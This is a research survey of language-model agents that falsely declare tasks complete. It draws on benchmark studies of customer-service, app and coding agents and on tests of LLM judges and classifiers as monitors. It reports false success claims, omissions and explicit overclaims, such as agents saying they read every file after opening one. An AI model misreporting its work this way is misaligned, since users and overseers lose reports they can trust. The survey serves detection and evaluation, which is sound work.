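# Premature declarations of task completion by language-model agents

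## How an agent declares a task complete, and how the claim can be false

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. In most setups the agent decides when the work is over, and it usually says so in a closing message. Sometimes that message is wrong, as when it mentions a refund that never went out or describes a program as fixed when it still crashes. Advani (2026) points out in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that a crash or a refusal at least alerts somebody, whereas a false report of success leaves the customer thinking the matter is closed.

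Coding agents often misreport their work in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents had written for developers with records of what the agents had done. 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Not all such claims are about completion, but in a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

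### The agent loop

Suppose a user types, "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon and text my sister the new time." The model can only produce text, so it cannot change the appointment or send the message by itself. The software around it, called the harness, supplies a list of tools (one for the clinic's booking system and one for text messages) and runs the tools the model calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, then replies with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs any calls and returns the results to the model, which replies again. In the dentist example, the agent requests the free times from the booking system and gets back 14:00 and 15:30. It requests 15:30, reads the system's answer, and then texts the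 sister. Finally it writes, "You're booked for Thursday at 15:30, and your sister knows." This reply contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and passes the text to the user.

The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. During the run, the model works from that record, which has to fit into its context window. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which can omit details of the user's original instructions.

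OpenAI's *Running agents* gives essentially the same stopping rule: the loop returns a result once the model produces a final answer and asks for no more tool work. This rule checks only whether the model has more to request, without checking the clinic's diary. Anthropic's harness still labels a run that ends this way "success", to distinguish it from runs that hit a limit or an error. A developer can add a check that runs when the agent finishes, but the basic loop does not include one.

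### Forms of declaration

The most familiar way for an agent to declare a task complete is in its closing message. Anthropic's worked example ends with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The tests do pass in that example, but an agent could write the same sentence if they did not.

Other harnesses require the agent to end the run by choosing a special action, with a name such as DONE or "submit", which may include a status field. In AppWorld, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built on simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, the agent's last call writes "success" or "fail" into a database. A status field looks more precise than a sentence, but it can be less informative. Advani examined 8,190 AppWorld runs by agents of four designs. Agents of two of the designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", regardless of how the task had gone. Another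 3,120 runs, spread over all four designs, ended with no status.

An agent can also hand over the work, such as a saved report or a piece of code, and say little about it. Because the user asked for finished work, they will normally assume that what they received is finished.

### Five endings that are easy to confuse

The dentist request can end with the agent doing the job and saying so, but it can also end in at least five other ways that matter for what follows.

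| Ending | What happens in the dentist example |
|---|---|
| False success claim | The agent writes that the appointment is now on Thursday at 15:30. The clinic has no such booking. |
| Omission | The booking failed. The agent writes only that it has texted the sister. |
| Honest failure report | The agent writes that the clinic's system rejected the change and that the old appointment stands. |
| Run cut off by a limit | The agent has found a free time, but the harness stops the run before it can book. |
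| Run that continues past the goal | The booking and the text are both done. The agent looks up free times again and texts the sister twice. |

An omission can mislead the user without containing a false sentence, so researchers can easily miss it when they search closing messages for phrases like "successfully booked". In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore count omissions separately from explicit overclaims, then add the two together as "misleading" reports.

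An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. Unlike a false success claim, an overclaim can accompany a correct result. For example, the agent overclaims if it books Thursday correctly but says it first checked the time with the sister when it hadn't. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can also describe unfinished work accurately.

An agent stopped by a limit has not declared its task complete. OpenAI groups turn limits with runtime failures, and treats a run waiting for human approval as paused, to be resumed later from the same point. A researcher who records either case as the agent giving up will blame the model for a stop imposed by the harness.

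None of these categories depends on the agent's intent. Smyth and colleagues state that their definition requires no inference about intent, and ordinary error can produce a false claim. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 kinds of fault in agent systems, includes "Stopping Too Early" and attributes it to hasty judgment from partial signs of success. In its example, a group of agents produces a design and stops as if the job were finished, and the agents that should have built and tested it never start.

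Yang and colleagues describe a case that also looks like an honest mistake. A developer reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist by the time the program needed them. But the code discarded every command it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment, and the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. Some models' false claims may come closer to deceit, but comparing a claim with the result cannot show whether they do.

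### Premature and missed termination

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, put the idea of stopping too soon into a formula. Their tool, AgentScope, reads the trajectory of a failed run and looks for the step that went wrong. It extracts the end requirements from the instructions, meaning whatever the final output has to contain, and then tests one condition:

*premature termination = not goalMet(final output, end requirements)*

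The function goalMet is itself a call to a language model, which answers yes or no.

This condition doesn't specify who ended the run, so taken literally it also covers a run that the harness cut off. A stricter definition of a premature stop would also require that the agent chose to end the run. The condition is also defined in terms of the agent's output, which is appropriate when the output is the product, as when a search question asks for three facts and the agent gives two. But in the dentist request, "You're booked for Thursday at 15:30, and your sister knows" contains everything the user wanted to hear, so a judge who reads only that sentence could well pass it. For tasks that change something outside the conversation, the final state must replace the final output in the formula.

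The mirror image is missed termination, where the agent has finished and carries on. Bi and colleagues define it in these terms:

*missed termination = a final output exists, and the agent keeps acting after it*

Their two conditions are not quite symmetric, because premature termination depends on whether the output meets the requirements, while missed termination depends only on whether activity follows the final answer. An agent that announces success, notices a mistake and goes back to repair it would therefore count as a case of missed termination, even though going back was the right thing to do. This happens in the AppWorld data, where Advani found that agents that started looking around again after sending their completion message were more likely to end by reporting failure honestly.

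### Outcome checks and their errors

An outcome check can show that a completion claim is false because it tests the resulting state, such as a database, a set of files or a running program, without relying on what the agent says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a web shopping task, the equivalent is to confirm that the shop's system holds the order, since a confirmation page can appear without one. An LLM judge is a language model that decides from a record whether another model's work succeeded. That record usually includes the agent's own words, which may sway the verdict.

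Outcome checks are programs that people write, and they go wrong. Several of the errors Anthropic describes consist in rejecting good work:

- On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One fault was a grader that expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. After repairs to the tasks and grading, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.
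- METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found tasks of its own that told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it. Agents that followed the instruction failed.
- In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some tests looked for a script at a file path that the task had never mentioned.
- On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the task for it.

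In each case, an agent that said "done" could have been right, or at least blameless, but the check would have marked its claim as false. Checks can also pass work that is wrong. Yang and colleagues cite research on incorrect repairs that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, had counted as solved. A check covers only what its designer thought of, so one that queries the clinic's diary will not detect that a text never reached the sister.

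### Three rates

A researcher who compares agents' claims of completion with checks of the outcome can calculate three different figures, any of which may be reported as "the false success rate."

P(claim | failure) is the share of failed runs in which the agent tells the user it succeeded. It is the natural measure for comparing how candidly agents of different skill report their failures.

P(failure | claim) is the share of success claims that are false. Users want to know this share when deciding whether to check work that an agent has reported as "done".

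P(false claim) is the share of all runs that end in a false claim of success. A company that runs an agent ten thousand times a day needs this rate to estimate how many failures will go unnoticed.

The figures can differ widely for the same agent. A hypothetical agent, for example, always claims success when it succeeds, and also claims it in 60% of its failed runs. It attempts a thousand easy tasks and then a thousand hard ones.

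| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, all claiming success | 900 | 100 |
| Failed runs | 100 | 900 |
| Failed runs that claim success | 60 | 540 |
| Share of failed runs that claim success | 60% | 60% |
| Share of success claims that are false | 6% | 84% |
| Share of all runs that end in a false claim | 6% | 54% |

The agent's habit has not changed at all. What changed is how often it fails. If f is the failure rate, c the chance of a claim after a failure and s the chance of a claim after a success, then

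*P(false claim) = f × c*

*P(failure | claim) = f × c / (f × c + (1 − f) × s)*

Both depend on f, but P(claim | failure), which is c, does not. A very capable agent can therefore have a high P(claim | failure) and still mislead few people, because it seldom fails. In Advani's counts for tau2-bench, for instance, false claims occurred in 36% of failed runs but only 6% of all runs. If an agent claims success every time, c and s in the formula are both 1, so P(failure | claim) equals f and the user learns nothing from the claim beyond the failure rate.

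Measures of overclaiming also depend on the choice of denominator. Smyth and colleagues counted 409 explicit overclaims, which are 36% of all their runs, or 53% of the runs in which the agent had left part of the work undone. Runs without any declaration lower P(claim | failure) if they stay in the count of failures. Advani removed them from the AppWorld figures, so those figures describe only runs in which the agent made a declaration.

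Errors in the outcome check distort all three rates, most of all on tasks where the agent usually succeeds. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of the 900 successful runs on the easy tasks, it counts 18 correct claims as false, which raises the number of false claims from 60 to 78. On the hard tasks, the same error rate raises the number only from 540 to 542.

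## Customer-service and personal-app agents checked against a database

A customer-service agent's claims are fairly easy to check because most of its work is recorded in a database. If the agent says it has refunded $686 to a customer's card, the database should contain a record of the refund. Advani compared agents' claims with database records for thousands of runs on tau2-bench and AppWorld.

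*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer support for an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a written policy on what it may do for customers. A second language model plays the customer. After the conversation, a program checks the result. For airline and retail tasks, it compares the database with the expected one and checks that the agent passed on any required information. For telecom tasks, it tests conditions such as whether the customer's phone now has service.

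Advani collected 9,876 graded runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen models. The agents passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

### Sorting the failures by closing message

Advani searched the agents' closing messages to customers in the 1,730 failed runs for two sets of phrases. The first set signals completion and includes phrases such as "successfully", "has been", "all set" and "refund of $". The second signals failure or a handover and includes phrases such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". Advani counted the 616 messages that matched only the first set as false successes and the 753 that matched only the second as honest failures. The remaining 361 matched both or neither and were classed as ambiguous.

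The labels cover more than their names suggest. A run that ends with the agent asking for permission to proceed is counted as honest, although the agent hasn't reported a failure. A run can also be labelled a "false success" when the agent's message is true. Suppose a customer wants one order cancelled and the address changed on another, and the agent only cancels the first order and writes "your order has been cancelled". The run counts as a false success because the check fails the whole task, although the message is closer to an omission than a false claim.

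Human annotators labelled 200 of the failed runs, 100 from each of the two clear groups, before seeing the labels from the phrase search. They agreed with the phrase search in 183 cases (91.5%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators less often, in 83.5% of cases. The sample excluded the 361 ambiguous runs, which add more uncertainty than the labelling errors do. If all of them contained a false claim, false successes would make up 56% of failures instead of 36%.

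The three rates follow from these counts, with one assumption. Advani sorted only the failed runs, so the number of successful runs in which the agent claimed success is unknown. If the agent did so in all 8,146, then

*P(claim | failure) = 616 / 1,730 = 35.6%*

*P(failure | claim) = 616 / (616 + 8,146) = 7.0%*

*P(false claim) = 616 / 9,876 = 6.2%*

The assumption makes little difference to the second figure, which would be 7.8% if a tenth of the successful runs ended without a claim. When one of these agents told a customer that a task was done, it was therefore right about 93% of the time. That is somewhat higher than the overall success rate of 82%, because in many of the failed runs the agent did not claim to have finished.

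Some of the 616 claims may have been correct, since the benchmark's answer key has faults. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the original tau-bench, the source of the airline and retail domains. They found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and retail customers who say "pay with the credit card" when they have several cards on file. Princeton's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The other 24 have problems such as expected answers that contain wrong passenger details or cancel a flight against policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in all three domains, according to its *𝜏³-Bench*.

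These audits can't be used to correct the count for Advani's runs, which used a different version of the tasks. But even a small error rate would matter. If the check had wrongly failed 2% of the successful runs, it would have mislabeled about 166 runs, most of which probably ended with a confident and accurate message.

### Airline, retail and telecom

The failures look very different in telecom. The table uses Advani's breakdown by domain, but the paper's text gives slightly different ranges for airline and retail, up to 52%. The last row is calculated from the breakdown.

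| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failures, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False successes, share of all runs | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can act on the records. In telecom, the customer also has a simulated phone with 30 tools, half for checking its state and half for changing it. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data is working, the customer can check the status bar and reply that it isn't. The agent then has a chance to fix the problem or report the failure before the conversation ends.

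That is a plausible reason for the low figure, but Advani warns against treating it as the cause. Only one domain is of this type, and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom also differs in other ways that could lower the figure. Barres and colleagues generated its tasks with a program and automatically verified that each listed solution leads to the required state, so bad answer keys should be rarer. Their simulated customer had an error rate of 16% in telecom and 40% in retail. An agent that acts on a wrong answer from the retail customer can fail the task and report success in good faith.

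The search phrases could also explain part of the gap. They suit refunds and bookings, but a message such as "your mobile data is working again" matches neither set. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because even if all the ambiguous telecom messages were false claims, the telecom share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

### Differences between models

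False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The two Claude models were at 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 were at roughly 40–50%. The models failed on different tasks, so these percentages don't measure only how honestly they report failure, but task differences alone would be hard-pressed to explain such a wide spread.

The Qwen model at the top writes out its reasoning before it replies. Advani inspected this reasoning in cases of false success and found that the model tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without looking up the result. The reasoning averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. Extended reasoning therefore did not prevent this model from making false claims. Advani did not run the same model with its reasoning turned off, so it is unclear whether the reasoning made false claims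 more likely.

### Personal apps

AppWorld agents finish by filling in a status field, so no one has to interpret a closing message. Advani compared that field with the benchmark's tests of what had changed in the apps. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs included in the analysis.

Which runs counted has a large effect on that number. Advani applied two filters:

- Advani dropped the two agent designs that never wrote "fail". Keeping them would have raised the figure, since every failed run in which they declared anything ended in a false claim.
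- Advani also left out runs without a status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 of these. If all of them failed, which is likely but not certain, then the agents wrote "success" in only 49% of all their failed runs.

This left 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures. Agents using the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, and 71% of those claims were false, compared with 7% on tau2-bench. Much of the difference is due to the models used, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. These date from around 2024, so the 71% figure is not an estimate for current agents.

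Agents claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest of three difficulty levels, 76% on the middle level and 70% on the hardest. Easy tasks have fewer failures, so they don't necessarily produce more false claims in total. On easy tasks, agents that made false claims stopped after an average of 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure made 37. On the hardest tasks the order reversed, with an average of 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission.

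False claims were also more common in some apps than in others. Agents claimed success in 94.5% of failed Spotify tasks and 65.2% of failed Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that an order or payment that doesn't go through is harder to overlook than an incomplete search of a music library. The sequences of calls fit this explanation. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data, such as liked songs or past payments, and changed little or nothing, while agents that admitted failure had often tried to place the same order several times.

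### Why a language model is a poor judge of these transcripts

A company can't compare every real conversation with a known correct answer, so many have an LLM judge read the transcript instead. Advani measured how well such judges separate false successes from real ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

The monitor gives each run a suspicion score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half:

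*AUROC = P(score of false success > score of real success) + ½ P(equal scores)*

Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each false success with each real one gives six pairs. The false success has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect monitor gets 1, and a figure below 0.5 means real successes tend to score higher than false ones. The measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

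The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each one classified tau2-bench transcripts from a set of 295 as "completed" or "not completed" and gave a confidence score. Advani turned each answer into a suspicion score, so "completed" with 0.8 confidence became 0.2 and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.8. Sonnet 4.5 had the best result under every prompt.

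| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.576 |
| The conversation without the closing message | 0.640 |
| The conversation and a checklist of things to verify | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.605 |
| An instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The conversation and the benchmark's own task specification | 0.632 |

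The last row is the most surprising, because that specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, and the judge could in principle have checked each one. Missing information evidently wasn't the main obstacle.

Advani's explanation is that a confident closing message sways the judges. To test this, Advani compared the judges' suspicion scores for false successes and honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that relied on the records would have scored them about equally, with an AUROC near 0.5. The actual AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30. The judges usually recognised a failure when the agent admitted it, but gave much lower suspicion scores when the agent claimed success. Hiding the closing message raised Sonnet's score, as this explanation predicts. However, it did almost nothing for Llama and lowered DeepSeek-R1's score a little, so the closing message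 can't be the full explanation.

On AppWorld the best judge reached only 0.54, which Advani presents as a second failure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 200 runs were failures, half with a false "success" and half with an honest "fail". The correct answer to "Did the agent complete its task?" was therefore always "no", and a flawless judge would have scored about 0.5.

A judge did much better in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). Mohammadi simulated a refund desk with a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure, then inserted a single fault into some of the runs. In 200 runs the fault left the reply to the customer unchanged, for example when the agent paid a refund without checking eligibility. A judge given only the request and the reply could not tell these runs from correct ones, and it flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi gave the same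 model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

The fault most like a false success was an invented promise that Mohammadi added to the agent's reply. The step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50 such promises, and 8 of those 9 involved the same sentence. The judge could follow a procedure well and still fail to compare the agent's words with the record. The refund desk was also simple, with six steps in a correct run and a short written procedure. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt brought no comparable gain on tau2-bench, where the judge must apply long policies to varied requests.

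The judge models in both studies are no longer recent, and a current model might do better. Neither study supports using a judge before testing it on runs with known outcomes.

### Classifiers that count words

Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on the closing messages of false and real successes. The simplest one counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, gives more weight to those that appear in few messages (TF-IDF), and feeds the results into a logistic regression. A second feeds the same counts into a collection of decision trees (XGBoost), and a third is a small neural network, DeBERTa. On tasks that had not appeared in the training data, their AUROCs were 0.849, 0.825 and 0.827, so the neural network did no better than the simplest classifier.

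The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the judges received none. It may also be circular, because Advani identified the false successes by their wording and then trained the classifiers on wording. No false success could contain "I cannot", but a real success could, for example if the agent rightly refused part of a request. A classifier could exploit that difference without learning anything about failure, and "I cannot" was among the phrases the XGBoost classifier relied on most.

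Advani ran two checks on this. Removing the 30 most influential words and phrases lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939, and training on the conversation without its closing message still gave 0.924. However, such high scores occurred only when runs of the same task could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier may have partly recognised tasks on which agents often fail. The score on new tasks, about 0.83, is the one to compare with the judges' 0.64.

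A third argument rests on AppWorld, where the XGBoost version of the classifier reached 0.953 from only the names of the calls, with labels taken from the status field. But Advani's test groups for that classifier add up to exactly the 1,879 failed runs, so it was separating false claims from admissions of failure, which anyone can do by reading the status field. The score doesn't measure the harder and more useful task of telling false claims from real successes.

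The classifiers worked well on new models but poorly on new kinds of work. When Advani left one model family out of training and tested on it, XGBoost's average AUROC was 0.913. When Advani trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the logistic regression's AUROC to 0.83 but lowered XGBoost's to 0.54.

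Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give another reason for caution about detectors that read text. On tau-bench, they tested a related method that measures how far a run's text lies from that of known successes. It scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when an open model did, although the agent was the same. Counting the steps in a run scored 0.716 in the second setting. Length isn't dependable either, since failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks and slightly shorter in the retail tasks. In most of the failures in their data, the agent gave up or handed the customer over, so the scores don't directly apply to false successes.

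### What a monitor would catch in practice

Advani also calculated how many false successes a company would catch if people reviewed only the most suspicious 10% of runs. With the XGBoost classifier, that group contained 72% of all false successes (recall), and half of the runs in it were false successes (precision). The best judge's recall was only 13%.

The gap between 72% and 13% overstates the classifier's advantage. The quantities obey a simple identity:

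*recall × share of false successes in the data = precision × share of runs flagged*

The classifier's figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of its test data. The judge's precision of 58% implies that false successes made up about 45% of the data it was tested on. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can't catch more than 22% of them, however good the monitor is. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, and it still favours the classifier. On the runs where Advani compared the two directly, a weighted mix of both scores did slightly better (0.855) than the classifier alone (0.834).

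If a company's agents claimed success 10,000 times a day and 700 of those claims were false, flagging 10% of the claims would mean reviewing 1,000 conversations. Reviewers would find about 500 false claims and 500 false alarms, and the classifier would miss another 200 false claims. Advani therefore recommends using the classifier to decide what people should review first, and checking claims directly against the database where the stakes are high. The classifier takes about a millisecond per prediction, compared with around four seconds for a call to a judge.

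### Correct tool calls that leave the wrong records

A monitor could also ignore the agent's words and check its tool calls, assuming that an agent which made the right kind of call without an error has probably done the work. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which runs agents on simulated business tasks, shows how often this assumption is wrong. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox starts each attempt from a fresh set of records and compares the final records with the expected ones.

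The benchmark built on it has 507 tasks in online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had each model attempt every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its attempts, followed by GPT-5.4 at 65.4%. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks but passed all 20 attempts on only 128 of them, or 25%. Seeing an agent complete a task correctly once is therefore weak evidence that its next report of completion will be true.

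Li and colleagues then examined 121,680 runs by 12 models. Of these, 79,853 had failed, and they counted how many of the failures looked complete from the outside. Each row below adds a condition to the row above it.

| Appearance of the run | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with the completion marker and no open question | 84.9% |
| It had also made at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
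| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

These figures are not rates of false success claims, because the agent has to write the marker to end the conversation even after admitting that it couldn't do the task. The table does show that a monitor using all three signs would miss two-thirds of the failures.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents that speak on the phone, uses a much stricter count. Its reviewers included only cases in which the agent said an action was complete before it had evidence from its tools, without any such evidence, or despite evidence to the contrary. They found at least 27 such cases among 1,290 failed criteria (2.1%), spread across 10 of the 11 agents. One call can fail several criteria, so this figure isn't comparable with Advani's 36%, which is a share of failed runs.

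Two cases from ThinkingBox show why checking tool logs catches some false claims and misses others. In the first, a bank employee asks for an upgrade from read-only to write access to an internal system. The agent requests the new access, and the tool returns an error because the employee already has an account there. The agent should have revoked the old access first. Instead it writes, "I've updated your access accordingly." Comparing this message with the last tool result would reveal the contradiction.

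In the second case, a customer of the insurance company wants more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent looks up her history and finds two earlier extensions in the past year, the maximum for her type of account. It grants a third anyway, closes the ticket and tells her the new due date. Every tool call succeeded, and every statement about the extension is true. The error is the decision to grant it, so only someone who knows the policy or has the expected records to compare with would find it.

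Li and colleagues put 10.3% of failures, averaged over 14 models, into this second category, in which a change goes through but leaves the wrong records. They put 79.9% into a category for tool errors, failed lookups and similar problems from which the agent didn't recover. Because they assigned that category first, a run with both problems appears only there, so the 10.3% figure undercounts wrong changes. In 77.6% of the failures from the 12-model analysis, at least one database field had the wrong value.

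The database check also doesn't reliably show whether the agent told the customer the truth. In one run, a customer asked about the status of her support ticket, and the agent found the ticket and described it correctly. The run failed because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold, which the customer had never mentioned. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the check doesn't cover the final message, so an agent that changes the right records can pass even if it tells the customer something false.

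Li and colleagues tried one remedy, training a model with the database check as its reward. This raised the pass rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8%. Fewer failures mean fewer chances to falsely claim success, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether the trained model made such claims less often on the tasks it still failed.

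## Coding agents asked to review every file

The evidence that an agent reviewed a file is in its trajectory, which contains whatever text the agent saw from each file. Unlike issuing a refund or making a booking, reviewing files leaves no outside record to check afterwards. If an agent writes that it read all 221 files, but no text from 46 of them appears in any tool result, it has overclaimed.

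Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, make this comparison with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five review tasks and ran each model 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's security safeguards made it refuse the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

### The five reviews

Each task asks for a one-page brief on a large set of files, in which the researchers have planted a few defects.

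| Task | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,000 | Four, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
| Security review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 54,000 | One, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 100,000 | Four, including a missing authorisation check |
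| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 381,000 | Three incorrect proof steps |
| Planning a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 133,000 | Three, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

The eight proprietary models have context windows of at least 500,000 tokens. The proofs would fill 76% of the smallest window and each of the other sets 27% or less, so these agents had room to read everything. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that context limits affected the other four models, which are open-weight.

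The proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code for the three Claude models and Codex for the three versions of GPT-5.6. The downloadable models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash) ran in Claude Code. No limit cut off any run, but eight runs by DeepSeek and Qwen ended without a review, some with a message that work was still under way. Smyth and colleagues repeated those eight, so their results cover only runs that produced a review.

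### How a run gets its label

A program first works out which files the agent saw. A line such as "return None" can occur in dozens of files, so finding it in a tool result doesn't show which file it came from. The program therefore keeps only lines that occur in a single file, ignoring capitals and punctuation when comparing lines. A file counts as touched once one of its unique lines has appeared in a tool result visible to the model.

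This standard is generous because a search that displays one line of a file counts as touching it. Only 19.3% of runs displayed every unique line. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% displayed less than half of the lines. In one proof review that the benchmark counts as complete, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 files, displayed 57% of their lines, and wrote that it had read all the files and checked their proof steps.

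The standard is strict about searches. If an agent searches 100 files for passwords and finds matches in three, only those three count as touched, even though the search covered all 100.

Runs that touched every file need no further label. For the rest, an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decides how the agent described its coverage:

- An **admission** discloses the gap. After reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 gave that number and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".
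- An **omission** leaves the gap out without claiming a complete reading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but it had seen text from only 136 of them.
- An **explicit overclaim** states that the agent read everything. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proof files "in full" after opening one.

This judge has an easier task than the judges on tau2-bench, which were poor at recognising false successes. The program has already established that the review is incomplete, so the judge only has to interpret what the agent wrote about it. Smyth and colleagues had it label every incomplete run eight times, and all eight labels agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, both of which count as misleading.

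Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a judge may make the same mistake eight times. A Claude model might also read the phrasing of other Claude models more favourably. Some support for the general method comes from Yang and colleagues, who built a detector that compares coding agents' reports with their trajectories. The detector is the model GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on common forms of misreporting. They tested it against human labels on 419 reports, using the F1 score:

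*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The detector scored 93%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A model can evidently do this kind of labelling well with guidance on what to look for, although that result comes from a different model and different reports.

### One run from start to label

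In one Claude Code run, Claude Opus 5 worked through a payments service's code and wrote a brief on whether to release it. In the brief's note on scope, it said that it had read all 221 modules, about 11,500 lines, and added "not a sample".

The program then found unique lines from 175 files in the trajectory. Opus 5 had seen 66% of the lines and nothing from 46 files. The review was therefore incomplete, so the run went to the judge, which labelled it an explicit overclaim.

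The brief itself was useful. Opus 5 had found three of the four planted defects:

- One part of the service checked permission for the first account in a batch and then posted entries to all of them.
- Another sent a transfer to an outside payment system before checking that the customer was allowed to make it.
- Customers who changed a quarterly or annual plan had their charges adjusted on the basis of a monthly price.

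The defect it missed was in the account statements, where the running balance ignored whether money was coming in or going out. The code was in one of the 46 files. A manager reading this brief would have seen three serious, correct findings and an assurance that nothing was left to read, and would have had little reason to ask someone to look at the rest.

### Unread files and misleading reports

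Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of the reports from those runs, the judge labelled 409 explicit overclaims, 213 omissions and 152 admissions. The overclaims and omissions are misleading, and these 622 reports account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

At least 53% of the "I reviewed every file" claims were false. The exact share is unknown because the judge did not label the 366 runs that touched every file, but even if all 366 of those reports claimed a complete reading, 409 of the 775 claims would be false. On tau2-bench, about 7% of success claims were false. The two figures concern different kinds of claim, but they suggest that a claim about thoroughness deserves much less trust than a claim about a refund.

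Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Exaggeration by agents that had almost finished therefore does not explain all of the false claims.

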